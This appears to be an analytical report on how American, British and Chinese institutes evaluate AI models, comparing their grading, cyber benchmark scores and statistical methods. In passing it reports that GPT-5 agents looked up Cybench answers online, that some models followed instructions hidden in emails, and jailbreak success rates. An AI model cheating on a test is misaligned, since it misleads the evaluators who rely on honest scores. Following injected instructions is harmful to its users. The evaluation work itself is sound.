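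Australia's team provided the Mandarin results. The closed model refused 56 percent of openly malicious fraud tasks in English and 38 percent in Mandarin. On malicious tasks involving sensitive data, it beat the open-weight model by 34 percent to 10 in English but trailed it by 17 percent to 21 in Mandarin. If an American tester had used the English tasks and a Chinese tester the Mandarin ones, they would have disagreed about which model was safer. However, there were only 29 such tasks, so the open-weight model's 4-point lead in Mandarin amounts to a single task.

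### Human and model graders

Software can check a flag or the answer to a mathematics problem, but deciding whether a long answer about tax fraud is harmful takes judgement. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so testers increasingly use another language model, called a judge model. The multilingual exercise compared a judge model with human annotators. Their verdicts differed on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, followed by Telugu at 15 percent and Mandarin at 10.6 percent.

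Japan's detailed counts show how disagreement between human annotators and the judge changes a score. On 400 Japanese answers from one model, the annotators found 81 unacceptable. The judge flagged 41 of these and no others, so it rated 90 percent of the answers acceptable, compared with the annotators' 80 percent. The gap was wider for refusals, of which the annotators counted 152 and the judge 67. On the other model's answers, the judge missed 19 of 30 unacceptable ones. Both graders ranked the two models in the same order, but a report based on the judge alone would have shown about half as much harm, or less.

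According to Vij and colleagues, the most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then helped anyway, because the judge often accepted the warning as sufficient. Irrelevant details could also change the judgement. One prompt asked for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The judge accepted the English version, whose hero was called Caleb, but rejected the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name, because it seemed to endorse illegal weapons.

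Judges did worse when grading agents, whose records include every tool call as well as the final answer. UK AISI reports an average disagreement with human annotators of about 23 percent for one judge and 28 percent for the other. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the humans.

Two graders can give similar overall scores but disagree on particular types of task, and rivals who compare only the overall scores would miss this. Japan's team broke down its English results for one of the agents by type of task. Multiplying its percentages by the number of tasks shows that the human annotators and the judge each passed 88 of the 156 tasks (56 percent). But the judge passed 15 more of the openly malicious tasks than the humans did (61 against 46) and 15 fewer of the tasks with hidden instructions (10 against 25), so the totals matched.

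Better instructions may remove some of these errors. The judges had to work out whether each task was malicious, and they classed a transfer of money from stolen accounts as innocent. France's team pointed out that the testers already knew each task's type. It wrote an alternative prompt that asked the judge only about the outcome and tried it in a full run as a proof of concept, but did not measure it against the original.

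Human annotators are an imperfect standard too. Four South Korean reviewers sometimes disagreed markedly with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. A French and an English annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French one thought the detail amounted to usable instructions. Several languages had a single annotator. Japan's team noted that annotators in the multilingual exercise could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made the annotators and the judge appear to agree more than they did. The organisers kept the verdicts separate in the agent exercise, and that change could explain part of the higher disagreement there.

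Japan's team reports that the open-weight agent passed seven of the 25 vague but innocent tasks in English (28 percent), while Australia's team reports three (12 percent). The report does not explain the difference. Australia's team attributes most of the failures to tools that did not work, so the two teams may have classified those cases differently.

Australia's team also found that one judge disagreed with its Mandarin annotators on 34 percent of fraud tasks and 52 percent of leakage tasks. The main text of the same report puts that judge's disagreement at no more than 36 percent in any language, but it excludes cases the annotators could not assess. Australia's team says such cases raised its figures. Unless rival testers agree beforehand on how to count unclear cases, they could report different rates for identical judgements.

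### How large a gap is normal

Only the pilot lets outsiders compare the institutes' scores directly. Vij and colleagues do not report the separate Japanese and Australian runs alongside Singapore's, and Seah and colleagues report the hacking results by model, not by institute. The baseline for how much cooperating testers' scores differ therefore comes from three institutes running one model on two tests. On GSM8K, the gap between their scores was 6.5 points before the joint repairs and 1.6 points after them. On SQuAD2.0, where the teams chose their own prompts, the gap was 9.4 points.

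A gap of 5 to 10 points between American and Chinese testers on a shared public test would not by itself be a reason to suspect either side of cheating, because allies with no motive to mislead one another differed by as much. Larger gaps could also be innocent, because agreement was easier in the pilot. Llama got nearly everything on GSM8K right, so no tester's score could be much higher, and both tests used English questions with fixed answers. Rivals who wrote tasks in their own languages and graded them by their own standards would add the differences described above.

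Rivals would also lack most of what helped the allies to close their gap. The pilot teams met every week, exchanged code and logs, and debugged together. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran the main tests for everyone and sent out one annotation guide with a calculator for the results. The annotators discussed unclear cases as they arose and added a category for them. Much of the consistency in the later exercises came from having one team run the tests, which two rivals working in parallel would not have. They also could not easily exchange logs from tests on cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the logs contain the tasks.

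Without shared logs, Singapore's partners would have known only that its score was 6.5 points lower than the American one. They could not have known whether the cause was a faulty parser, a damaged model file or a deliberately low report.

Part of the method would still work between rivals. GSM8K and Intercode are public, so American and Chinese testers could swap complete logs from them without revealing anything sensitive. If they then used the same harness for their secret tasks, they would already have found any general fault in its parsing or token limits. They could also exchange their token budgets, numbers of attempts and counting rules in advance, as the pilot's members proposed for their own future tests. Only the owner of a secret task could find a mistake inside it, such as a wrong file name. Seah and colleagues recommend that testers read the transcripts and check that success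 was possible on every task, which each side could do alone.

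## What American, British and Chinese testers have already published

American, British and Chinese testers have evaluated some of the same open-weight models without any agreement to do so, and their reports amount to a rough trial of parallel testing. CAISI and UK AISI both tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory both tested DeepSeek-R1-0528, the May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1. R1-0528 is the only open-weight model known to have published scores from both an American and a Chinese tester on the same tests.

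The table draws on CAISI's reports, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). For the two newer open-weight models, it gives a lag, which is how much later each was released than a closed model with similar scores. The closed models are Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT series.

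| Model version | Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All domains combined | Near GPT-5.2, about 6 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber tests combined | Near Opus 4.6, about 4 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Near Opus 4.6, 4 months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Attack on a simulated network | Near Opus 4.5, almost 7 months behind |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek itself | Tests it selected | Near Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, about 2 months behind |
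| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Nine tests in five domains | Near GPT-5, about 8 months behind |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | 70 narrow cyber tasks | Near Opus 4.5, 5 months behind |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Attack on a simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5, which came out 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | CAISI | Cybench / GPQA / MMLU-Pro | 35.5 / 81.3 / 89.0 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Cybench / GPQA-Diamond / MMLU-Pro | 25.0 / 69.7 / 83.6 percent |

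### GLM-5.2 on American and British cyber tests

CAISI and UK AISI gave GLM-5.2 different cyber tasks and both placed it near Opus 4.6.

One of CAISI's main tests was ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model a copy of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it, and the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws and awards up to 16 flags for each, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4 percent of the flags, Opus 4.8 38.1 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2 percent. The other main test was CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, of which GLM-5.2 solved 39.3 percent. CAISI combined these results with older tests into a single cyber score, which put GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6, although CAISI had recorded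 a higher score for Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 46 percent, two months earlier.

The 70 British tasks are narrow, each requiring a particular skill such as reverse engineering or cryptography. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight call for an expert with at least ten years' experience. UK AISI allowed five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty.

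The institutes used separate tasks, so no single faulty task can explain this agreement, though the institutes share some software. The agreement is also fairly loose. The reference models are months apart (Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026), so two testers could both write "near Opus 4.6" even if their estimates differed by a month or so.

GLM-5.2 placed lower on UK AISI's other test, a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The model has to carry out a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell from the number of steps completed whether a model lacked the hacking skill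 for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, a Moonshot model whose weights were not yet public, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A joint result can't show how far the two institutes would have differed if each had worked alone.

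The published results include one accidental repeat. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on ExploitBench in the joint test, but 21.4 percent, with a standard error of 0.9, in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. The institutes do not explain the difference. It is small compared with Kimi K3's 8-point lead, but it gives some idea of how far a score can move even when the model and the test are the same and one of the testers took part both times.

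### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two, five or eight months behind

The figures for V4 Pro look much less consistent. DeepSeek's own results put it about 2 months behind the best closed models, and CAISI's put it about 8 months behind.

CAISI's results for each test explain most of this. On the five mathematics and science tests, V4 Pro was between 1 point behind Opus 4.6 and 5 points ahead of it. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real problems in public software projects, it was 5 points behind. The large deficits were on three other tests:

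| Test | What the model does | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solves hacking challenges | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Solves abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% |

DeepSeek's technical report featured none of these three. CAISI's mathematics and science scores alone would place V4 Pro beside Opus 4.6, roughly where DeepSeek placed it. So CAISI and DeepSeek mainly disagree about which tests matter, and their different conclusions don't imply that either misreported a score.

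CAISI's three mathematics tests are too easy to separate strong models. GPT-5.4 mini, a much weaker model than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's combined scale, scored only 2 points below it on each test. A model can therefore match Opus 4.6 in school mathematics and still be far behind it on harder work, so CAISI's 8-month figure is the better guide to difficult tasks.

It is less clear why V4 Pro does worse on the other three tests. DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on two of them, because PortBench is held out and ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set has had only limited exposure. Public tests may have leaked into V4 Pro's training data and raised its scores on them. But V4 Pro also trailed on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a hacking test that CAISI describes as public. The tests also differ in difficulty and in how long the model must work on its own, and CAISI's figures cannot separate the effects of these differences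 from those of prior exposure. The hacking score is an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used a statistical model to fill in the rest.

Chance alone can hardly explain the difference between 2 months and 8. On CAISI's combined scale, V4 Pro scored 800, plus or minus 28 points, and Opus 4.6 scored 999. If GPT-5, which came out about six months before Opus 4.6, also scores near 800, the best models gained roughly 33 points a month, and V4 Pro's margin equals less than a month of progress. The weighting matters more. CAISI counted each of its five domains equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine tests, so it carried as much weight as three mathematics tests combined. CAISI's results table for GLM-5.2 had no abstract reasoning test.

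UK AISI's 5-month lag covers only narrow cyber tasks. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro scored below Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and was not among the best cyber models even at its release, so the lag there must be longer than 7 months. UK AISI tested the same model in both cases, and only the kind of task differed. CAISI gave no separate cyber lag when it reported on V4 Pro in May, so the two institutes' estimates measure different things and don't contradict each other.

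Most of the spread from 2 to 8 months can therefore arise within a single tester's results. CAISI's tests range from no deficit against Opus 4.6 to a large one, and UK AISI's two figures differ by at least 2 months. The two testers also measure different lags. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while UK AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models at the time were Chinese, so both comparisons covered the same models.

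Testers also choose whether to give each model the same number of tokens or the same amount of money. UK AISI capped each run of The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, which at advertised prices cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for V4 Pro. For $85, an attacker could make one attempt with Opus 4.5 or about 70 with V4 Pro, and would need only one to work. At equal spending, V4 Pro may therefore be less far behind than its average progress suggests. UK AISI thinks its figures slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it did no special elicitation for them.

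### Developers' claims and SWE-bench Verified

Z.ai also rated its model more highly than the independent testers did. It claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent on that test, and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent.

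Prior exposure to test questions cannot be the whole explanation here either, because GLM-5.2 also scored lower on SWE-bench Verified, which is public. CAISI measured 75.3 percent for GLM-5.2, 79 percent for Opus 4.6 and 87.1 percent for Opus 4.8. But Z.ai limited its claim to cases where the models use similar numbers of tokens. CAISI capped token use, and models under the same cap may still use very different amounts, so its results do not test exactly what Z.ai claimed.

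CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of its system prompt, agent software and token budget. The budget was 500,000 weighted tokens per task, half what CAISI allowed on PortBench. Every token the model writes counts in full, every new token it reads counts 23 percent, and all input, including text the model rereads at each step, counts a further 2 percent. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens and reads 400,000 new ones, with 10 million tokens of input in total, would use 100,000 + 92,000 + 200,000, or 392,000 weighted tokens. A tester who counted every token equally would stop the same agent at a very different point.

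A developer who publishes a higher SWE-bench Verified score than CAISI's has therefore not necessarily inflated it. If CAISI's settings lower every model's score by about the same amount, CAISI's ranking is still sound. But a model that needs many steps to finish would lose more points than one that needs few, so CAISI's comparison would be unfair to it.

### The Chinese reports

Shanghai AI Laboratory finished its first round of tests, on 18 models, on 10 July 2025. Thirteen were open-weight, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, and the other five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tests covered seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

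Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts its findings into coloured zones. A model that crosses a "red line" poses an intolerable danger, and its developer should suspend development or release. A "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and models below it are in the green zone. The laboratory found that no model crossed a red line, and that none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, as were some reasoning models for deception and self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

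It tested hacking with Cybench, the set of 40 tasks that the allied institutes also used in their agent exercise. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored highest of the 18 models, solving ten tasks (25 percent), while OpenAI's o4-mini and two of Anthropic's Claude models each solved nine. GPT-5 had not yet come out, so this result does not conflict with CAISI's later finding that DeepSeek was well behind the best American models.

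In its second round, in February 2026, the laboratory added harder scenarios and tried out remedies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 models, seven of them open-weight. Agents solved easy and moderately difficult Cybench tasks but failed those that needed long plans, and they seldom recovered from a wrong first attempt. The team expanded its own test of autonomous attacks to 32 simulated environments. In the deception work, training on data that was only 1 to 5 percent bad made a model dishonest in unrelated areas. The team also devised a training method that reduced how far persuasion shifted models' opinions by up to 62 percent.

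Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that follows models from 15 developers in several countries. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the results of the first edition, which covered the third quarter of 2025. Concordia calculates a risk index from each model's capability and safety scores. Over the preceding year, the highest index rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. Reasoning models were much more capable than others but no safer. Open-weight and closed models were broadly similar in capability and safety, except that open-weight models scored notably lower on biological risks.

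Jailbreak tests by Concordia, a Chinese organisation, support CAISI's results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that R1-0528 answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American comparison models. Concordia tried 31 jailbreak methods on a wider range of models and scored each model's resistance out of 100. Only the Claude and GPT families, from the same two American companies that did best in CAISI's test, stayed above 80 throughout. But Concordia also found that the loss-of-control risk of Grok, from Elon Musk's American company xAI, rose sharply, while DeepSeek's cyber, biological and chemical risks rose and then fell.

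### One model, three shared tests

American and Chinese scores overlap little because the testers have kept choosing slightly different models. Liu and colleagues tested GLM-4.7 and the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, while CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Llama-3.1 405B, the model the allied institutes used in their pilot exercise, but ran different tests. CAISI has also run Alibaba's QwQ on Cybench, but it counted cases of cheating rather than solved tasks. Most of CAICT's results are anonymous.

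The model version greatly affects the results. CAISI found that the original DeepSeek R1 solved 16.7 percent of Cybench, while R1-0528 solved 35.5 percent. Two testers who both reported a score for "DeepSeek R1" could therefore differ by about 19 points without either making a mistake.

CAISI scored R1-0528 higher than Shanghai AI Laboratory did, by 10.5 points on Cybench, 11.6 on GPQA and 5.4 on MMLU-Pro, a large test of academic and professional knowledge. The first two gaps are slightly wider than the largest that the allied institutes found in their pilot. The American tester gave the Chinese model the higher scores, which is the opposite of what national bias would be expected to produce.

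Differences in method could account for much of the Cybench gap. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran each task once and stopped the agent after 30 messages, or 15 rounds of acting and reading the result, which is a tight limit for a hacking task. The laboratory noted that DeepSeek's model sometimes used up its rounds on hard tasks. CAISI allowed 300 messages per task on ExploitBench in 2026, and in the allied agent exercise a low token limit roughly halved success on Cybench. CAISI must also have averaged several runs, because its score of 35.5 percent on 40 tasks equals 14.2 tasks, and a single run would give a whole number. Repeated runs make an average steadier but do not raise it, so the message limit is the more likely cause.

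Cheating does not explain CAISI's higher score for DeepSeek's R1-0528. Cybench is public, so an agent with internet access can look up the answers, but CAISI searched its transcripts for this and found three cases with GPT-5 and none with R1-0528.

The GPQA gap looks more like an error. Shanghai AI Laboratory gives R1-0528 the same score, 69.7 percent, as DeepSeek-V3-0324, which does not reason at length before it answers. R1-0528 scored 86.7 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems and V3-0324 scored 53.3 percent, so a tie on graduate-level science is surprising. The laboratory took some scores from a public leaderboard and ran the rest itself. Someone may have copied a figure into the wrong row, or the software may have cut off or misread R1-0528's long answers. CAISI's table lists the test only as "GPQA", but its later reports use the Diamond set. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions,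 so the 5.4-point gap on that test represents about 650 answers, far too many to be luck if both testers ran the full set.

Even the assumption that both sides tested the same weights relies on the model's name. CAISI ran downloaded weights on local machines, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran most open-weight models on its own chips but used DeepSeek's models through the developer's service, where it could not check which weights were in use.

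The gap may be much larger on closed models. Concordia's highest Cybench score for any model in its first edition was 40 percent, while CAISI recorded 73.5 percent for GPT-5. Concordia's biology results include GPT-5, so it probably ran Cybench on that model too. The three answers that GPT-5 found online could explain at most 7.5 points of the difference. Both Chinese testers' Cybench scores are low compared with CAISI's, for American and Chinese models alike, which suggests that the difference comes from how they run the test.

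### What each side counts as unsafe

CAISI measures ability and safety separately. Shanghai AI Laboratory combines them on Cybench by defining a model's safety score as 1 minus its success rate. R1-0528 therefore gets 0.75, but would get about 0.65 using the higher success rate CAISI measured. NIST listed DeepSeek's weak hacking performance among the model's shortcomings, whereas the same weakness raises a model's safety score on the Shanghai scale.

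The laboratory's approach makes some sense for open-weight models, since anyone can remove their refusals. But it leaves out the model's willingness to help, which CAISI's results suggest varies with how a request is worded. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, the model refused most of them, even with a jailbreak. It never refused when CAISI asked it to build working exploits for ten ExploitBench tasks without stating any malicious purpose. In UK AISI's tests, V4 Pro occasionally declined a task, usually in reverse engineering, but complied when asked again.

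GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look as unsafe on this test as one that gave right ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory tests knowledge, refusal, and whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. The protocol test comes closer to measuring how much a model would help someone in practice.

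Only the American side tests for political content. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. Later that year it asked models a larger set of questions and measured the average share of party talking points their answers agreed with. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the share was about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who used only English would have missed most of this agreement. The GLM-5.2 report of July 2026 contains no such test.

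China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. An answer that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan would therefore count against a model at CAISI but could help its developer comply with Chinese law. Better testing would not resolve this conflict, because the two sides disagree about what a good answer is. *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, an article in the US publication Just Security, argues that ideological alignment with a foreign adversary is measurable and that standards for trustworthy models should cover it, alongside jailbreaks and back doors.

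A comparison could leave out political content, as the Chinese testers already do when they study severe risks. It is not among Shanghai AI Laboratory's seven risk areas or Concordia's four. The difference over loss of control is harder to deal with. Both Chinese organisations test for signs of it, such as dishonesty. In September 2026, Wagner and Lindblad noted in *AI Safety in China* that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. CAISI's reports on Chinese models concentrate on cyber ability, safeguards and security, and include nothing like the Shanghai tests of deception or self-replication.

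### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek evaluation to make a political point when it came out in September 2025. He said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese reader could reasonably suspect that CAISI had looked for tests on which DeepSeek would do badly. CAISI addressed that suspicion in its V4 Pro report, saying it had committed to the set of tests before seeing the results. Outsiders cannot confirm this without a dated public record, and even such a record would not show whether the tests were fair.

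CAISI's results are some evidence of its good faith. It gave R1-0528 higher scores than a Chinese laboratory did, and it reported that V4 Pro cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. It also praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking by instructions hidden in emails or documents. In 2025, agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow such instructions. None of the public attacks CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded, although automated attacks tailored to each model worked on it sooner than on the American models.

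When CAISI compared safeguards, it tested GPT-5.5 and the Opus models with their companies' added protections switched on, including programs that screen for dangerous requests, but tested the Chinese models as released, with no added protection. This matches how people use these systems, so the comparison is fair to a customer choosing between them. But part of the American advantage comes from software outside the model, so the results do not show that Chinese developers train their models less carefully. Comparing the Chinese models with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss would be a better test of that, since neither side would have added filters.

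PortBench is harder to check because CAISI wrote the test, runs it and publishes only the scores. Those scores are the main evidence against Z.ai's claim about coding. CAISI promised in May 2026 to describe the test in depth, but a description would not let a Chinese tester rerun it. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond are public, so a laboratory in Shanghai could check CAISI's figure of 39.3 percent for GLM-5.2 on the hacking challenges and replace the estimated 32 percent for V4 Pro with a full measurement.

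## Separating the tester, the model and chance

On Cybench, CAISI gave DeepSeek-R1-0528 a score 10.5 points higher than Shanghai AI Laboratory did. A message limit is the most likely reason, but the two scores alone also fit other explanations. CAISI's method may raise every model's score, it may suit this model better than others, or the gap may be due to chance. To tell these explanations apart, both testers have to run several of the same models and know how much their own results vary by chance.

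### The parts of a score

Statisticians write each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model + tester + tester–model interaction + noise

In an invented example, an American tester, A, and a Chinese tester, B, each put 300 dangerous requests to the same two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, and report how often each model complied.

| | American model | Chinese model | Tester's average |
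|---|---|---|---|
| Tester A | 20% | 45% | 32.5% |
| Tester B | 12% | 25% | 18.5% |
| Model's average | 16% | 35% | 25.5% |

The overall mean is 25.5 percent. The Chinese model's average is 9.5 points above the mean, which is the model term, and A's average is 7 points above the mean, which is the tester term. Adding both terms to the mean gives a predicted result of 25.5 + 9.5 + 7 = 42 percent for A's test of the Chinese model. A reported 45 percent, and the remaining 3 points are interaction, noise or both. To separate interaction from noise, the testers need to estimate the noise, either from repeated runs or from a formula for random sampling.

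A tester effect is a difference between two testers' scores that appears on every model they both test. A strict grader would produce one. A tester–model interaction is a difference that appears on only some of those models. Favouritism could cause it, but so could a chat template that fails on one model.

Research on judge models suggests that tester effects could be large. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), a judge's general leniency or severity accounted for over 94 percent of the variance in a score from one judge on 80 questions, each answered once. A longer test averages out luck with individual questions but not the judge's leniency, so if A and B used different judges, asking 10,000 questions instead of 300 would not make their scores converge. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that when several providers' models scored the same texts, only 34.4 percent of the variation came from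 differences between the texts.

Whether two testers agree can also depend on how agreement is measured. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) applies the same equation to judges and calculates two measures of agreement, one that ignores a constant difference between judges and one that counts it as disagreement. If tester A scores three models at 10, 20 and 30 percent and tester B scores them at 20, 30 and 40 percent, the first measure is a perfect 1 and the second is 0.67. Rivals who report that their results "agree" should say which measure they used.

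### Repeatability and reproducibility

Chemical laboratories have the same problem when they analyse one water sample and get different results. *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, part of the international standard ISO 5725, distinguishes two kinds of variation. Repeatability describes how much results vary when one laboratory repeats a measurement within a short time, using the same method, staff and equipment. Reproducibility describes how much results vary when different laboratories apply the same method to identical items, using their own staff and equipment. The reproducibility variance is the repeatability variance plus the variance between laboratories.

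If errors follow a normal distribution, two single results from the same laboratory will differ by less than 2.8 standard deviations in 95 percent of cases. For some AI tests this limit is wide. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of one configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks in which an agent uses software tools. Scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so the limit is about 15 points. Part of the variation came from the grader, which wrote new marking criteria for each task on every run. If A and B each ran this test once, a 12-point difference between their scores would not be evidence that their methods differed.

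The limit also helps interpret GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a score of 24.4 percent in the later British–American test, which is 3 points higher than the score in CAISI's own report. If both scores had CAISI's standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.9 points, a gap due to chance alone would be below 2.5 points in 95 percent of cases, so the institutes may have changed a setting between the tests.

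The best available figure for reproducibility comes from the allied pilot. The three institutes' GSM8K scores before their joint repairs had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, which implies a reproducibility limit of about 9 points between any two institutes' scores. Three institutes are too few for a reliable estimate, and no comparable figure exists for American and Chinese testers.

ISO's definitions are meant for laboratories that all measure the same thing in the same way, so they fit parallel testing imperfectly. When testers use different secret tasks, differences between the tasks add to the differences between the testers. ISO's 2022 draft of the standard also notes that a laboratory's effect is relative to the average of all laboratories rather than the true value, and that it can vary with the level measured. A strict tester might therefore add 3 points to one model's low compliance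 rate and 10 to another's high rate, without favouring either model.

### Why the models must come from both countries

Suppose A and B had tested only the Chinese model, and A counted 45 percent of its answers as harmful while B counted 25 percent. A might be strict and count any answer that gives useful detail as harmful, or it might be biased and apply that rule only to Chinese models. Either would produce the same 20-point gap. Testing five more Chinese models would not show which is true, because a strict tester and a biased one would both produce a similar gap on each.

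Testing an American model too can separate the two explanations. If A is strict with all models, it should also report more harm than B on the American model. If it is strict only with Chinese models, the two testers should roughly agree on the American one. In the example, the gap on the American model is 8 points, which suggests that A is somewhat strict in general and perhaps stricter with the Chinese model. Suitable American open-weight models include OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama.

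The comparison still does not show who is responsible. A may be too harsh or B too lenient on the Chinese model, or the two testers may differ in how they treat the American model. If the gap on a French model such as Mistral Large were also about 8 points, the Chinese model would be the exception. A British tester's results could then suggest whether A or B had departed from common practice, if both accepted Britain as neutral.

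Nationality may also be correlated with another cause of the results. If B wrote its prompts in Mandarin and the Chinese model had better safety training in that language, B would find less harm in the Chinese model without favouring it. Each tester would have to run part of the test in both languages to check for this.

### The same figures on different scales

A found the Chinese model 25 points worse than the American one, while B found it 13 points worse. These gaps differ by 12 points. If all the answers are independent, each of the four compliance rates, p, has a variance of p(1 − p)/300. Adding the four variances and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4.8 points. Dividing 12 by 4.8 gives a z-score of about 2.5. Chance alone produces a z-score beyond 2, in either direction, in only about one case in 20, so a Chinese official could present the result as evidence that A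 was biased.

That evidence disappears when the scores are compared in log-odds, another common scale. The odds of compliance are the number of harmful answers divided by the number of safe ones, so a compliance rate of 20 percent means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Statisticians often compare the logarithms of odds because percentages cannot go below 0 or above 100, and gaps between them tend to shrink near those limits. In log-odds, A's two scores differ by 1.19 and B's by 0.89. The difference between those gaps is 0.29 with a standard error of 0.29, so z is about 1.0, which chance could easily produce.

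The two calculations make different assumptions about how an unbiased but more lenient tester would behave. Both use B's score on the American model to determine how lenient B is, but they predict different scores on the Chinese model. The table adds a simple assumption that B overlooks a fixed share of harmful answers.

| Assumption about B's leniency | Predicted score on the Chinese model | z-score of the departure |
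|---|---|---|
| It lowers every score by the same number of points | 37% | 2.5 |
| It divides the odds by the same factor | 31% | 1.0 |
| It misses the same share of harmful answers | 27% | 0.3 |

B actually reported 25 percent. If its grader misses two harmful answers in five, that would account for almost all of the difference. Such a miss rate is realistic, because the judge model in the allied multilingual exercise missed about half of one model's unacceptable answers in Japanese.

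Percentage points suit a government that wants to know how many more harmful answers the public would receive. Odds or shares may be better for judging whether a tester was fair, because a difference in grading rules does not necessarily change every score by the same number of points. The testers have to fix the scale in writing before they see the results, because otherwise each can pick the one that supports its case.

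A small z-score does not rule out a tilt in A's testing either. On the log-odds scale, the 95 percent interval runs from a slight tilt in favour of the Chinese model to a tilt against it that more than doubles the odds ratio. The testers would need about 380 prompts per model on the percentage-point scale, and about 2,300 on the log-odds scale, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of this size.

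The choice of scale may also affect claims about the technology race. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the gap between American and Chinese models widens on CAISI's scale but stays roughly constant on the index of the firm Artificial Analysis. CAISI and Artificial Analysis also use different tasks, so the scale may not be the reason. Still, an increase from 90 to 95 percent multiplies the odds by about as much as one from 50 to 68 percent, so a gap can shrink in percentage points while it stays constant in log-odds.

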